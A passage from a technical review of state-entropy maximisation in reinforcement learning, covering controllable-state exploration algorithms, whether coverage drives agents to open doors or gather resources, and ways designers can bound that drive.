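A state is L-controllable if some policy reaches it from the start in at most L steps on average. Lim and Auer showed that finding all such states can take exponentially many steps, because the route to one may pass through places the agent can't reach reliably. Suppose the only action at the start, apart from resetting, leads to one of ten rooms at random, and every room has a door to the same hall. The hall is two steps from the start, whichever room the agent lands in. Reaching a particular room takes 19 steps on average, because the agent has to reset and try again whenever it lands in the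 wrong one. With L = 3, the hall is controllable but the rooms are not, and to learn the route to the hall the agent would have to find the right door in every room.

The definition of autonomous exploration therefore covers only incrementally L-controllable states. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build the set of these states in layers. It begins with the starting state. Each new layer adds every state the agent can reach in at most L steps on average if it resets whenever it leaves the set built so far. The process ends when no more states qualify, and the resulting set is always finite, even in an infinite environment. In the ten-room example with L = 3, the set contains only the start. On the endless line with L = 100, it contains the 201 cells within 100 steps of the start.

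Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, argue that policies that maximise entropy may not learn to reach any chosen state effectively. Their algorithm, DisCo (Discover and Control), keeps a set of states it can already reach and a list of candidates. It repeats these steps:

1. Travel to each known state, try every action there many times, and add any new states to the candidates.
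2. Discard candidates that the agent is too unlikely to reach in one step from any known state.
3. For each remaining candidate, compute the shortest route that the data so far could plausibly allow.
4. If the nearest candidate is at most L steps away by this optimistic estimate, add it to the known states. Otherwise stop.

DisCo also stops if no candidates remain after the second step, whereas state entropy provides no such stopping rule. After stopping, DisCo recomputes the routes, since states added late may offer shortcuts. Because the estimates are optimistic, it is very unlikely to miss a state that belongs in the set.

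The table compares bounds on the number of steps these algorithms need. S is the number of incrementally controllable states within a radius slightly larger than L, A is the number of actions, and B is the largest number of states in this set that a single action can lead to. The tolerance ε is relative, so a value of 0.1 allows errors of up to 10 percent of L.

| Algorithm | Steps needed, apart from constants and logarithms |
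|---|---|
| UcbExplore (Lim and Auer) | L³SA/ε³ |
| DisCo | L³SBA/ε² |
| VALAE | LS′A/ε², where S′ counts states within 2L |
| LAE (Chen and colleagues) | LSBA/ε² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | LSA/ε² |

Chen and colleagues include an extra factor of B for UcbExplore, but neither Tarbouriech and colleagues nor Gajane and colleagues do. UcbExplore also has an easier task, because any route of about L steps is good enough, even to a state next to the start. DisCo has to find a nearly shortest route, and LAE must come within a factor of 1 + ε of the shortest.

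*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022), which introduced VALAE, derives the lower bound from a tree of states. The agent can reach the goal from every leaf, but one hidden combination of leaf and action gets there slightly faster. The agent has to test the combinations to find it, so the number of steps grows with both S and A. LAE matches this bound when the layers are clearly separated, but Chen and colleagues note that this holds only when ε is at most 1/S and 1/L, because other terms dominate at lower accuracy. On the line with L = 100, ε would have to be below about half a percent.

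Tarbouriech and colleagues compared DisCo with UcbExplore on a small chain of states with L = 4.5, averaging over 50 runs. DisCo found all the controllable states sooner at each of three tolerances, and its lead grew as the tolerance shrank, as the bounds predict. The researchers removed constants and logarithms from both algorithms, so the proven guarantees don't apply to the versions they tested.

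Infinite environments remained difficult even after the change of goal. Lim and Auer allowed for them, but Tarbouriech and colleagues report a technical problem in that part of the analysis, which Lim and Auer acknowledged. DisCo avoids the problem by requiring a known upper limit on the total number of states. Chen and colleagues describe LAE as the first algorithm to work with a countably infinite number of states. One version starts with a guess at how many states are controllable and doubles the guess whenever the number of known states exceeds it. It also uses fresh samples to discard candidates that are too far away. Its bound therefore depends only on the states near the start.

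## Does the agent gain by making the reachable space larger?

In some bounded environments, an agent can add to the states it can reach, for example by opening a door or making a tool. Suppose it covers N states evenly, gains access to m more, and then covers all of them evenly. Its entropy rises by

log(N + m) − log N = log((N + m)/N).

Adding ten states to a space of ten raises the maximum state entropy by 0.69 nats, while adding ten to a space of a thousand raises it by 0.01. The gain depends only on the ratio of the new size to the old, so going from a million states to two million also adds 0.69. If an agent opens one ten-state room after another, the second room adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the hundredth 0.01.

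An agent that only maximises entropy is just as willing to open the next room despite these diminishing returns, because each room raises the effective number of states by ten, and any policy that maximises the effective number also maximises entropy. The logarithm matters when the agent weighs entropy against something else. If access to ten more states reduces task reward by 0.1 per step and entropy has a weight of 1, the agent gains from the addition only if it could previously reach 95 states or fewer.

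### The first visit

A new state may add little to the total and still earn a large reward at first. Akshay and colleagues work out what happens when a small share of visits, ε, moves from a state with share u to a state the agent has never visited. The new state contributes ε · log(1/ε). The old state keeps a share of u − ε, and each unit of that share contributes at least log(1/u), because the state is now rarer than before. Entropy therefore rises by at least

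ε · log(1/ε) − ε · log(1/u) = ε · log(u/ε).

If the agent moves a share ε of its visits from a state with share u to a newly reachable state, entropy rises by at least log(u/ε) per unit of share moved. This gain per unit grows without limit as ε shrinks. It is at least 2.3 nats when the agent moves a tenth of the original state's share, and at least 13.8 nats when it moves a millionth.

The reward −log d behaves the same way. If the agent has visited every known state 1,000 times and a new one once, it earns about log 1,000, or 6.9, more in the new state than in any other. This difference is the same whether there are ten known states or ten thousand, and it shrinks as the new state's visit count approaches that of the others. But the agent receives the extra reward only after it has reached the new state, so the reward can reinforce a discovery without guiding the agent to it.

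### A locked door

Opening up new states usually takes time, and that time also counts towards the state-visitation distribution. Suppose an agent lives in a room of ten states, plus an eleventh state in which it stands at a lock. With the door shut, even coverage gives log 11, or 2.40 nats. Opening the door adds ten states but keeps the agent at the lock for a fraction f of its time. If it divides the rest evenly over the other 20 states, its entropy is

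h(f) + (1 − f) · log 20,

where h is again the entropy of a two-way choice.

| Policy | Time at the lock (percent) | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door shut | 9.1 | 2.40 | 11.0 |
| Open it | 4.8 | 3.04 | 21.0 |
| Open it | 20 | 2.90 | 18.1 |
| Open it | 40 | 2.47 | 11.8 |
| Open it | 50 | 2.19 | 8.9 |

Opening the door increases the agent's entropy until f, the share of visitation weight on the lock, reaches about 0.43. An agent in a 100-step episode would therefore spend up to 42 steps at the lock to double the number of states it can reach. With discounting, an agent that starts at the lock would spend up to 55 steps there at γ = 0.99 and about 557 at γ = 0.999, provided it can spread its remaining weight evenly. If the door stays open for good and the objective counts long-run visits, any finite amount of work is worthwhile, because its share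 of the run shrinks to zero. This does not hold for a lever that the agent must keep returning to, since f then never falls.

The threshold of 0.43 assumes that the agent makes the same choice in every run. The usual objective averages visits over runs, so the agent can also open the door in only some of them. At f = 0.5, opening it in 30 percent of runs gives 2.58 nats, compared with 2.40 for never opening it and 2.19 for always opening it. The inequality from Akshay and colleagues explains why. As the probability of being in the unvisited room approaches zero, the entropy gained per unit of added probability grows without limit, so opening the door in some runs raises entropy at any f below 1. If the designer scores each run separately, mixing doesn't help and the threshold applies.

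The gain also depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes whether the door is open, each of the eleven original positions counts twice, once with the door shut and once with it open. An agent that can open and close the door freely then has 32 reachable states instead of 21, and its maximum state entropy is 3.47 nats.

### When returns don't diminish

Movable objects have a much larger effect than rooms. If an agent can put each of k objects in any of ten positions, independently of the others, there are 10ᵏ arrangements. Each additional object multiplies that number by ten, so the thirtieth adds as much to the maximum entropy as the first, log 10 or about 2.3 nats.

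Access to another room also adds more entropy when the agent can move objects into it. Suppose the agent and ten objects can each be in any of ten positions, and a door leads to ten more. If the agent can carry everything through, the door doubles the number of positions available to the agent and to each object. The gain is 11 × 0.69, or 7.6 nats, compared with 0.69 nats with no objects.

An agent can get these gains only if it has enough time. A single run of 1,000 steps can visit at most 1,000 states, so the entropy of its state visits can't exceed 6.9 nats, and three objects already provide that much. The entropy of the state distribution averaged over many runs can be higher, because the agent can arrange the objects differently each time. Even then, if each object takes 20 steps to place, the agent can place at most 50 per run.

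The agent also needs to control the objects separately. If each object has ten possible positions, two that always move together have only ten arrangements instead of a hundred. An object that moves at random, independently of the agent, adds the same entropy under every policy, so the agent has no reason to touch it.

Estimators also limit the gain. The 100,000 samples behind each of Hazan and colleagues' entropy estimates for the Ant robot could register the arrangements of only five objects. Nearest-neighbour rewards have a similar weakness. If 512 samples fill a space with one coordinate per object, each scaled from 0 to 1, an eleventh object increases the distance to the nearest neighbour by roughly 10 percent, ignoring the edges of the space. A version of APT without the exponent would then give about 0.03 more reward per step, even though the exact entropy over ten positions would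 rise by 2.3. *METRA* (2023), which proposes a skill-learning method, argues that covering every state is often computationally infeasible in large spaces. In its experiments, pure exploration methods failed to cover even the 29-dimensional state space of the Ant robot.

### Robots that learned to move things

The clearest physical example is a robot arm that learned to open a real door. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, trained it from camera images without a task reward. They begin from the objection that a policy with high state entropy only knows how to keep its visits varied and can't perform a chosen task on request. Their agent therefore sets itself goals, each an image of a state to reach, and maximises the mutual information between goals and the states it ends up in:

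H(states) − H(states given the goal).

The first term rewards variety, and the second penalises uncertainty about where a given goal will lead.

Skew-Fit chooses the goals by repeating three steps:

1. Draw goals from a generative model of images, try to reach them, and store the states visited.
2. Resample the stored states, giving each a weight of qᵅ, where q is its probability under the model and α lies between −1 and 0.
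3. Train the model on this new sample.

If the door is open in 5 percent of the stored images and the model is accurate, α = −1 raises that share to 50 percent in the new sample, and α = −0.5 raises it to about 19 percent. The robot then practises opening the door more often, which produces more images of open doors. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution over valid states, even if the agent doesn't know beforehand which states are valid. The proof requires a space of finite volume and a policy whose final states are at least as varied as its goals.

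With Skew-Fit, the robot occasionally opened the real door after three hours and was nearly perfect after five and a half, with a final success rate of 95 percent. The same goal-reaching method without Skew-Fit only began to open the door after five hours. Each method had one run on the robot, but a simulated task gave a similar result. The rate at which an arm picked up a ball hardly changed after the first 100,000 steps with earlier methods, but kept increasing with Skew-Fit. Skew-Fit also did better on the simulated arm tasks than a bonus based on the work of Hazan and colleagues, so rewarding rare states wasn't enough to match it.

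Coverage leveled off in Pong and colleagues' simplest test, which used four connected rooms and a nearly perfect goal-reaching policy. The entropy of the goals rose until they covered all the rooms. In the door and ball experiments, the researchers measured success at reaching goals or the number of pickups, neither of which shows whether state entropy reached a ceiling.

Other agents have ignored objects. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) compared methods that learn varied behaviours on three simulated tasks with a robot arm and an object. Its own method, which favours states that are hard to control, was the only one that learned to manipulate the object. The others mostly varied the position of the arm, because they had little incentive to do anything harder. These methods don't maximise state entropy directly, but an entropy learner could get stuck in the same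 way. Moving the arm increases variety at once, while the much larger gain from moving the object comes only after the agent has learned to grip or push it.

Sometimes an agent enlarges its space in a way the designer didn't intend. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, trained a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze, and it learned to jump over the wall. None of the other exploration methods they tested found this route. Their method, C-TeC, rewards an action whose later states are hard to predict from it. With a perfect model, the expected reward is

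H(future states given the current state and action) + average of log p(future state),

where p measures how common a state is in stored experience.

The second term favours familiar states, unlike −log d, which favours rare ones. C-TeC therefore rewards actions that can lead to a wide range of places the agent has already seen. Once the agent gets past the wall by chance, the places beyond it enter its stored experience and become part of that range. Over five runs per method, C-TeC visited more distinct positions than APT in two mazes and moved a cube to more positions with a robot arm. This is evidence that a coverage-related reward can lead an agent past a barrier, although C-TeC doesn't maximise state entropy.

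In a simplified setting, Mohamed and colleagues also found that the agent's state visits generally have no easily reachable stable distribution, so its behaviour should keep changing as training continues. Its coverage may still stop growing, since the agent could keep shifting its visits among a fixed set of states indefinitely.

### Crafting and open-ended worlds

Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, gives an agent more ways to enlarge its reachable space. The agent can collect wood, build a table, make a pickaxe and then mine stone, and each step makes new combinations of possessions possible. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 adults, 26 children and several kinds of agent in a slightly simplified version. The people played for up to 20 minutes without instructions about what to achieve.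 The agents trained for a million steps, with 13 runs of each kind.

To measure entropy, Lidayan and colleagues described a state by what the player was facing, what the player carried and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. They left out steps that only moved the player. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Empowerment, which measures how much influence a player's actions have on the next state, rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be a more useful signal early in exploration and empowerment may be more useful later.

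Entropy can flatten even while players keep finding new states. If each episode brought the same number of new, equally visited states, entropy would rise by 0.69 between the first and second episodes but by only 0.04 between the 24th and 25th. Lidayan and colleagues' empowerment score is a sum over states, so it can grow in proportion to the number of states a player has explored. Part of the difference between the curves may therefore come from comparing a logarithm with a sum, which would also help explain why empowerment rose more steeply among players with high entropy. Plotting the effective number of states would be a better test of whether coverage had levelled off.

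People with higher entropy generally unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making tools. This is partly built into the measure, since a new tool changes what the player carries and so creates a new state. But APT, the agent rewarded for state entropy, had lower entropy than the other two kinds of trained agent, one rewarded for crossing into unfamiliar territory and the other for achievements and health. APT may still have increased entropy in its own learned representation, which could differ greatly from the description of states Lidayan and colleagues used.

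More recent tests used Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. Without a task reward, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than two prediction-error methods, a count-based method and random action. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that it does well in such games because it favours states that lead to many possible futures. Keller and colleagues also trained their agents on the game's task reward after exploration. The agent that had explored with Never Give Up's two novelty bonuses did best, scoring 15.8 after 500,000 further steps, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The latter would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score.

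These results support exploration rewards in crafting games, but the rewards that succeeded include more than state entropy. A new tool that led to many new states would score highly under the entropy objective, but the learner has to discover a long sequence of steps first. It can raise its entropy more easily by wandering across the map.

### Does coverage lead an agent to seek resources?

If an agent needs energy or tools to reach more states, maximising coverage could lead it to acquire them without a separate reward for doing so. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) make a closely related argument in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. They propose that animals seek food so that they can keep moving and acting, and that rewards are a means to this end. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes the proposal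 as reversing the usual account, in which curiosity serves the pursuit of reward.

The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) rewards an agent for the entropy of its action choices and the entropy of the states that follow, summed over future steps. Each entropy has its own weight, and later steps count for less. A dead agent has no choices and stays in one state, so it receives zero reward from then on. Survival therefore has value even though the designer doesn't reward it directly.

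Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four rooms, each with a food source in one corner. The agent used one unit of energy per step and could store up to 100. It headed straight for food when its energy was low and roamed otherwise. Over 50,000 steps, it visited every location unless each meal provided very little energy. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and one that moved at random starved before it had visited much of the grid.

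In another experiment, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. When the objective counted only the variety of the agent's own actions, the agent left the fence open about half the time. When the objective gave equal weight to the variety of the states that followed, including the pet's position, the agent left it open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but it is also an example of an agent enlarging a space because its objective counts the extra states.

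Enlarging the reachable space can change path entropy and state entropy by different amounts. An agent that chooses evenly among nine actions gets log 9, or 2.2 nats, of action entropy per step, whether it has one room or a hundred. Opening a second room adds nothing to this part of the MOP reward unless it brings new actions or helps the agent survive, but it can add up to 0.69 nats of state entropy.

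State entropy still gives an agent a reason to find food. If it covers 100 states evenly but spends the last half of a run dead, its entropy is 3.0 nats, compared with 4.6 if it survives and never enters the dead state. The incentive to store resources is limited. An inventory that can hold from 0 to 9 units adds at most 2.3 nats. To get all of that, the agent must hold each amount equally often, so it would carry 4.5 units on average and have to use or discard resources as well as collect them. Increasing the capacity to 99 units would raise the maximum by another 2.3 nats. The objective therefore rewards being able to hold a wider range of amounts more than keeping the inventory full.

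Research on empowerment broadens the argument. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach. Adding m states to the N already reachable therefore raises empowerment by log((N + m)/N), the same gain as for even coverage. The paper also cites a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, under certain symmetry conditions and with uncertainty about the reward, optimal agents prefer actions that leave many options open.

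However, an agent can have many options without using them. Ji and colleagues compare a hiker who stays on a peak, from which many trails lead down, with one who walks down a different trail each time. An agent that seeks states of high empowerment is like the first hiker, and one that maximises state entropy is like the second. The empowerment-seeking agent might open a door and stay beside it, while the entropy-maximising agent would spend time in both rooms.

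Ji and colleagues also show limits to the claim that having more options helps with later tasks. For finitely many states, they prove that empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt when the unknown reward is equally likely to point in any direction. If some directions are more likely than others, a state with high empowerment may give no such ability. In continuous spaces, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit for a smoothly varying reward stays arbitrarily small, so being able to reach a thousand nearly identical positions can raise empowerment and be almost useless for a task.

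Viteri and colleagues raise a different problem for MOP. They built a five-state environment in which one action reveals a hidden fact about how the environment works. With equal weights on action and state entropy, every optimal policy whose choices depend only on the current state takes that action only a third of the time. This weakens the case for expecting such an agent to look for resources it doesn't yet know about. It doesn't undermine the argument about food, because the agent in the four-room experiment already knew where the food was and what it did.

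## Can a designer set the limit?

A designer can change the maximum entropy by changing what counts as a state, without changing the environment. Suppose an agent moves around a room of 100 by 100 cells. If every cell is a state, entropy can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. If the designer instead groups the cells into 100 square blocks and counts visits to blocks, the maximum is 4.61 nats. The agent can reach that maximum by visiting one cell in each block, so the drive to cover states ends early and the agent gets no reward for exploring the other 9,900 cells.

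### Clocks and histories

Extra detail raises the ceiling, but doesn't necessarily lead to better coverage. Suppose the designer adds a clock, so that a state consists of a position and a time step. In an episode of T steps, each time step has a share of 1/T, which gives

H(position, time) = log T + average over time steps of H(position at that step).

An agent that stands still for 100 steps now scores 4.61 nats, the same as one that visits 100 different cells in a fixed order, because the clock puts both in a new state at every step. Only the second term differs between policies, and it rewards unpredictable positions at each step rather than coverage over the episode. If the designer scores each run separately, every run scores log T whatever the agent does, so the clock removes the drive.

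*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which a clock of this kind made an exploration method fail. The method, NovelD, gives a bonus only for observations that are new in the current episode. Observations in MiniHack, a set of tasks in computer-generated dungeons, include the time step, so every observation was new and NovelD failed completely. Counting only the agent's position let it solve a task with several rooms but not one called Freeze, while counting only the game's text messages had the opposite result. The test covered two tasks with five runs each, but it shows how much can depend on a hand-picked description.

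Henaff and colleagues' method, E3B, learns the description. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from two consecutive observations. Irrelevant details, such as trees moving outside a window, don't help with this prediction, so the network can discard them. It might also discard something important, such as a change that appears long after the action that caused it. E3B achieved the best results at the time on 16 MiniHack tasks.

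Using the full history as the state raises the maximum entropy much further. With four actions, deterministic movement and 100 time steps, the maximum is about 73 nats if the history records every action. An agent reaches it by choosing every action at random, as with trajectory entropy.

### Encoders as descriptions

When an agent sees only images, its encoder determines which states look different. APT's encoder outputs 15 numbers, each between −1 and 1, so every output lies in a 15-dimensional cube of volume 2¹⁵. The entropy of the outputs therefore can't exceed 15 · log 2, or 10.4 nats, in any environment. The actual limit is lower because *Behavior From the Void* normalises the 15 numbers together before squashing them into that range, which rules out most of the cube.

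An agent can still enlarge its space under this limit. If the encoder places every known room in a small part of the cube, images of a new room can raise the entropy. Once the images have spread through the whole cube, a new room has to share it with the old ones.

APT's encoder also keeps changing during training. Suppose training moves neighbouring images of a well-explored room from 0.9 apart to 1.1 apart. APT's published reward for visiting them rises from 0.19 to 1.64, so the agent is rewarded as if the room were new, although neither the room nor the agent's behaviour has changed. Dividing by the running mean of the reward can offset a stretch in the distances between all images, but not a stretch confined to one room. Seo and colleagues avoid the problem with a fixed random encoder, but such an encoder can never learn to separate images that it initially maps close together.

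### When the agent can't see the state

A rescue robot that maximises the entropy of its camera images could turn the camera in every direction without searching the ground. This example comes from Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *How to Explore with Belief*, who study agents with only partial information about the state. If S is the true state and X is the observation, the two entropies are related by

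H(S) = H(X) − H(X | S) + H(S | X).

H(X | S) measures noise, or how much observations vary when the state stays the same, and noise makes observation entropy overstate coverage. H(S | X) measures ambiguity, or how uncertain the state remains after an observation, and this makes observation entropy understate coverage. If all states look the same, for example, observation entropy is zero under every policy, so the agent has no reason to move.

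*The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, examines when observation entropy is good enough. (A POMDP is an MDP whose states the agent can't observe directly.) It proves that H(S) is at least H(X) − H(X | S), which also follows from dropping the ambiguity term from the equation above. High observation entropy therefore guarantees good coverage if the noise is low.

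An agent that maximises observation entropy can cover states unevenly when some states are noisier than others. Suppose one of four rooms has a television that shows one of ten pictures at random, while each of the other rooms always looks the same. If the agent can divide its time freely, it maximises observation entropy by making all 13 views equally common, so it spends 77 percent of its time in the television room. Its observation entropy is then 2.56 nats, but its state entropy is only 0.79, compared with 1.39 for even coverage. If every room had a similar television with its own ten pictures, the noise would add log 10 to every policy's observation entropy, and even coverage would still be best.

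Viteri and colleagues describe a machine that makes an agent choose between useful information and noise. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to find out whether an alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it doesn't inspect the machine, the display stays on and shows random colours and digits that depend on the agent's button presses. The agent observes the display and the alarm on alternate steps. The long-run entropy of its observations is zero if it inspects the machine and can reach 1.12 nats if it doesn't, so an agent that maximises observation entropy never inspects it.

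The experiments in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* used grid worlds with noisy position readings and averaged 16 runs. With little noise, agents that maximised observation entropy covered the true states almost as evenly as agents trained on the true positions. With more noise, their coverage was much less even than that of agents trained on the true positions. In a third grid, readings were almost random in one area and nearly exact elsewhere. Subtracting a penalty for observations that leave the state uncertain led the agent to visit places with reliable readings more often, which narrowed the gap.

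The penalty requires the designer to know how the sensors behave. It wouldn't help with the television, because every picture there identifies the room. Its theoretical justification is also doubtful, because it relies on a bound on H(S) − H(X) that comes to ½ · log N for N states that all look the same, while covering those states evenly gives a difference of log N. The experiments therefore support the penalty better than the proof does.

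In *How to Explore with Belief*, the agent instead assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. It then maximises the entropy of states drawn from these beliefs. The agent can raise this score by staying uncertain. If it stands still in the dark and considers ten positions equally likely, it scores close to 2.3 nats. Zamboni and colleagues call this hallucination and subtract a penalty for uncertain beliefs to discourage it.

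The tests used small grids, including one where the agent could observe only which half it was in. Agents that used beliefs coped much better with poor observations than agents that maximised observation entropy. The penalty either sped up learning or improved the final coverage, and it made the method less sensitive to errors in the beliefs. But an agent can assign probabilities only to states on the designer's list, so it can never believe that a room missing from the list exists.

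With several agents, the designer also chooses whose observations to count. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) distinguishes varied observations for each agent from varied joint observations for the team. Suppose two agents each cover ten positions evenly but always move together. Each agent's entropy is log 10, the maximum, but their joint entropy is also log 10, out of a possible log 100.

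### A target with edges

The limits so far are mostly side effects of the description, but a designer can also limit the drive deliberately. The locked door can again be used as a test. Opening it gives an agent with eleven states access to ten more, which raises its maximum entropy from 2.40 to 3.04 nats if nothing limits the drive.

State marginal matching can keep the agent out of the new room if the target is uniform over the original eleven states and zero everywhere else, because then any chance of entering the room makes the divergence infinite. The best policy covers the original room evenly and never goes through the door, though it may still open the door.

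If the agent can't avoid entering the new room by accident, the target has to give that room some probability. Lee and colleagues used a ratio of e⁻²⁰ for dropped blocks in the Fetch experiment. With that ratio, an agent that matched the target exactly would spend about two billionths of its time in the room. This protection depends on the weight of the entropy term. Multiplying that term by 250, as in the D'Claw experiment, would make each unwanted state 92 percent as likely as a permitted one.

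### A limit on costs

Constrained entropy maximisation keeps the entropy objective and adds a limit on harm. The version by Yang and Spaan (2023), *CEM*, assigns a cost to each unsafe event and requires the expected total cost over an episode to stay below a limit. They don't discount the costs, because a real limit such as a battery's capacity applies to the whole episode.

The algorithm runs the current policy and compares its average cost with the limit. It raises the weight on safety if the cost is too high and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under the limit. It then adjusts the policy to increase a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy, as MEPOL does, while reducing the weighted cost.

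Yang and Spaan ran CEM ten times in each of five simulated environments, including one where a car had to avoid fixed hazards and moving obstacles. MEPOL explored widely but broke the cost limits, and maps of its visits in three environments show that it covered the unsafe areas too. Two methods that reward random actions learned to stay safe but explored poorly in three of the five environments. Only CEM ended with both good coverage and acceptable costs. Its policies were also the best guides for learning later tasks safely, though a very cautious guide kept the agent safe but led to lower task rewards than learning from scratch.

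A cost limit restricts the agent's time in the new room only if the designer has assigned the room a cost. Suppose each step there costs 1 and the limit is 5 per 100-step episode. Ignoring the time it takes to open the door, the agent maximises entropy by spending 5 percent of its time in the room, the most the limit allows, and reaches 2.59 nats. If the room has no cost, the agent spends 48 percent of its time there without exceeding the limit. Even when the room has a cost, the limit applies to the average over episodes, so the agent could spend 50 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine.

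*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* calls CEM and similar methods heuristic. Its own method subtracts β times the square of any excess over the limit from the score. The final policy is guaranteed to come close to the best score and to exceed the limit by no more than a small tolerance. A squared penalty is very small when the policy only slightly exceeds the limit, so in the door example with β = 100, the best policy would spend 6.3 percent of its time in the new room instead of 5.

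The same method can limit how far the agent's visits diverge from those of a reference policy. If the reference policy never enters the new room, any such limit rules the room out, as a target of zero does. But if the reference policy spends even 0.1 percent of its time there, a limit of 0.1 nats lets the agent spend as much as about 3.7 percent.

### A threshold for entropy

A designer could instead stop rewarding entropy above a chosen level h, by scoring each policy with the smaller of H(d) and h. If h is 2.2 nats, the agent can reach it within the original room by covering the equivalent of nine equally visited states. A policy that opens the door and covers all 21 states gets the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. A small penalty for opening the door would make it prefer to stay in the room.

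The designer needs to know the original ceiling roughly. If h were 2.5 nats, the agent could reach it only by opening the door. Setting a threshold is even harder when the agent measures entropy with a learned encoder, because the entropy values depend on the scale of the encoder's outputs. Stretching 15 outputs by 10 percent adds 1.43 nats, so further training of the encoder could switch the drive on or off even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

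### A small weight beside a task

When the agent has a task, the designer can limit how much task reward it gives up for coverage by adding state entropy to the objective with a small weight α. The policy with the best combined score must score at least as high on that measure as the best policy for the task alone, so its loss of task reward can't exceed α times its gain in entropy. With N states, the loss is at most α · log N. For a million states and α = 0.01, the agent gives up no more than 0.14 of task reward per step.

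The limit grows only logarithmically if the agent can add states. It has a more serious weakness when visiting new states doesn't reduce task reward. Suppose all eleven original states are equally good for the task and the agent can divide its time freely. If each step in the new room reduces task reward by 0.02, the agent spends 11 percent of its time there at α = 0.01 and almost none at α = 0.001. If those steps don't reduce task reward, the agent covers all 21 states evenly at any positive α. Reducing α during training doesn't change this unless it reaches zero or becomes too small to affect learning.

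*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a different reason to include a small entropy term, which is that it protects the agent against changes in the task. Its main theorem imagines an adversary who changes the reward in each of S states after seeing the policy. Let c(s) be the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward in state s. The adversary has a budget ε and must satisfy

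α · log( (1/S) · Σ e^(c(s)/α) ) ≤ ε.

The worst average reward the agent can then receive is

(average task reward) + α · (H(d) − log S) − ε.

Maximising task reward plus α times state entropy is therefore the same as preparing for this adversary. When α is small, the adversary can't cut any one state's reward by much more than ε. A large α limits only the average cut, so the adversary can concentrate its cuts on a few states.

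For example, suppose α = 1, ε = 0 and an agent divides its time among four states 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The adversary does the most damage by cutting the reward in the first state by 1.03 and raising it by 0.92 in each of the others. This lowers the agent's average reward by 0.446, which equals its divergence from even coverage. If the agent visited all four states equally, the adversary couldn't reduce its average reward.

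The experiments compared agents rewarded for state entropy, agents rewarded for random actions, and agents with no entropy reward. The agents learned to cross an empty grid, which the researchers then changed. Each method had 25 training runs. For each entropy reward, the researchers chose the largest weight that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5 percent. The agents rewarded for state entropy also received some reward for random actions, to keep training stable.

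| Change after training | Result with state entropy |
|---|---|
| Large wall across part of the grid | clearly the best |
| Small obstacles scattered evenly | slightly behind random actions, better than no entropy reward |
| Goal moved to a random place | the best |
| Wall in front of a robot arm pushing a puck (separate task) | clearly the best |

These results support the idea that varied routes help when something blocks the usual one. On the robot arm, a larger weight made the agent more robust at first, but the benefit levelled off.

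The paper also proves that the protection is limited when changes affect how actions move the agent, because state entropy then gives only a lower bound on performance. No term that depends only on the policy and the original transitions can give the exact worst case. If every state had the same reward, changing the transitions would make no difference, so the term would have to be zero. Giving state entropy any positive weight can also lower the average of the worst outcomes by as much as one likes in some environments, because entropy doesn't favour safe, predictable routes.

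The benefit also depends on how many runs the agent uses to estimate entropy. With only four runs, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over random actions on the robot arm. With a single run, the agent can raise its estimated entropy by always taking the same longest route to the goal, which a single obstacle can block. Performance on the original task hardly changed with the number of runs, so a designer might not notice the problem before the environment changed.

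### When the description leaves something out

All these limits become less reliable if the agent can change something that its state description omits. Suppose the description contains only the agent's position, and a box blocks part of a corridor. Omitting the box removes one reason to move it, because moving it adds no entropy in itself. But clearing the corridor lets the agent reach more positions, which can raise its entropy.

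A target distribution over positions can't protect the box, and if the target includes the blocked part of the corridor, it gives the agent a reason to move the box. The target also can't rule out a new place that has the same description as an old one. If the agent records only its horizontal coordinates, an upstairs room has the same coordinates as the room below, so the agent can go there without penalty.

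A cost limit can protect the box because the cost and the entropy don't have to be computed from the same description of the state. A cost could be applied when a separate sensor detects that the agent has moved the box, even if the entropy estimate doesn't reflect the move. The limit fails if neither the sensor nor the description registers the change.

A threshold and a small weight still limit the agent's incentive, because they apply to entropy as the agent measures it. If the agent can reach the threshold without moving the box, it gains no further entropy reward by moving it. With a small weight, the agent gives up at most α · log N of task reward, where N is the number of positions in the description and doesn't grow with the number of ways to arrange the boxes. But neither limits the side effects, so an agent might move the box for an extra 0.001 of reward if it lost no other reward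 by doing so, even if the box was holding up a shelf.

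## Does a trained agent keep exploring when it is moved to a new or larger environment?

Once training stops, an agent explores a new environment only if the behaviour it has learned works there. An agent that is still learning from the coverage reward can adapt, but it first has to reach some of the new states.

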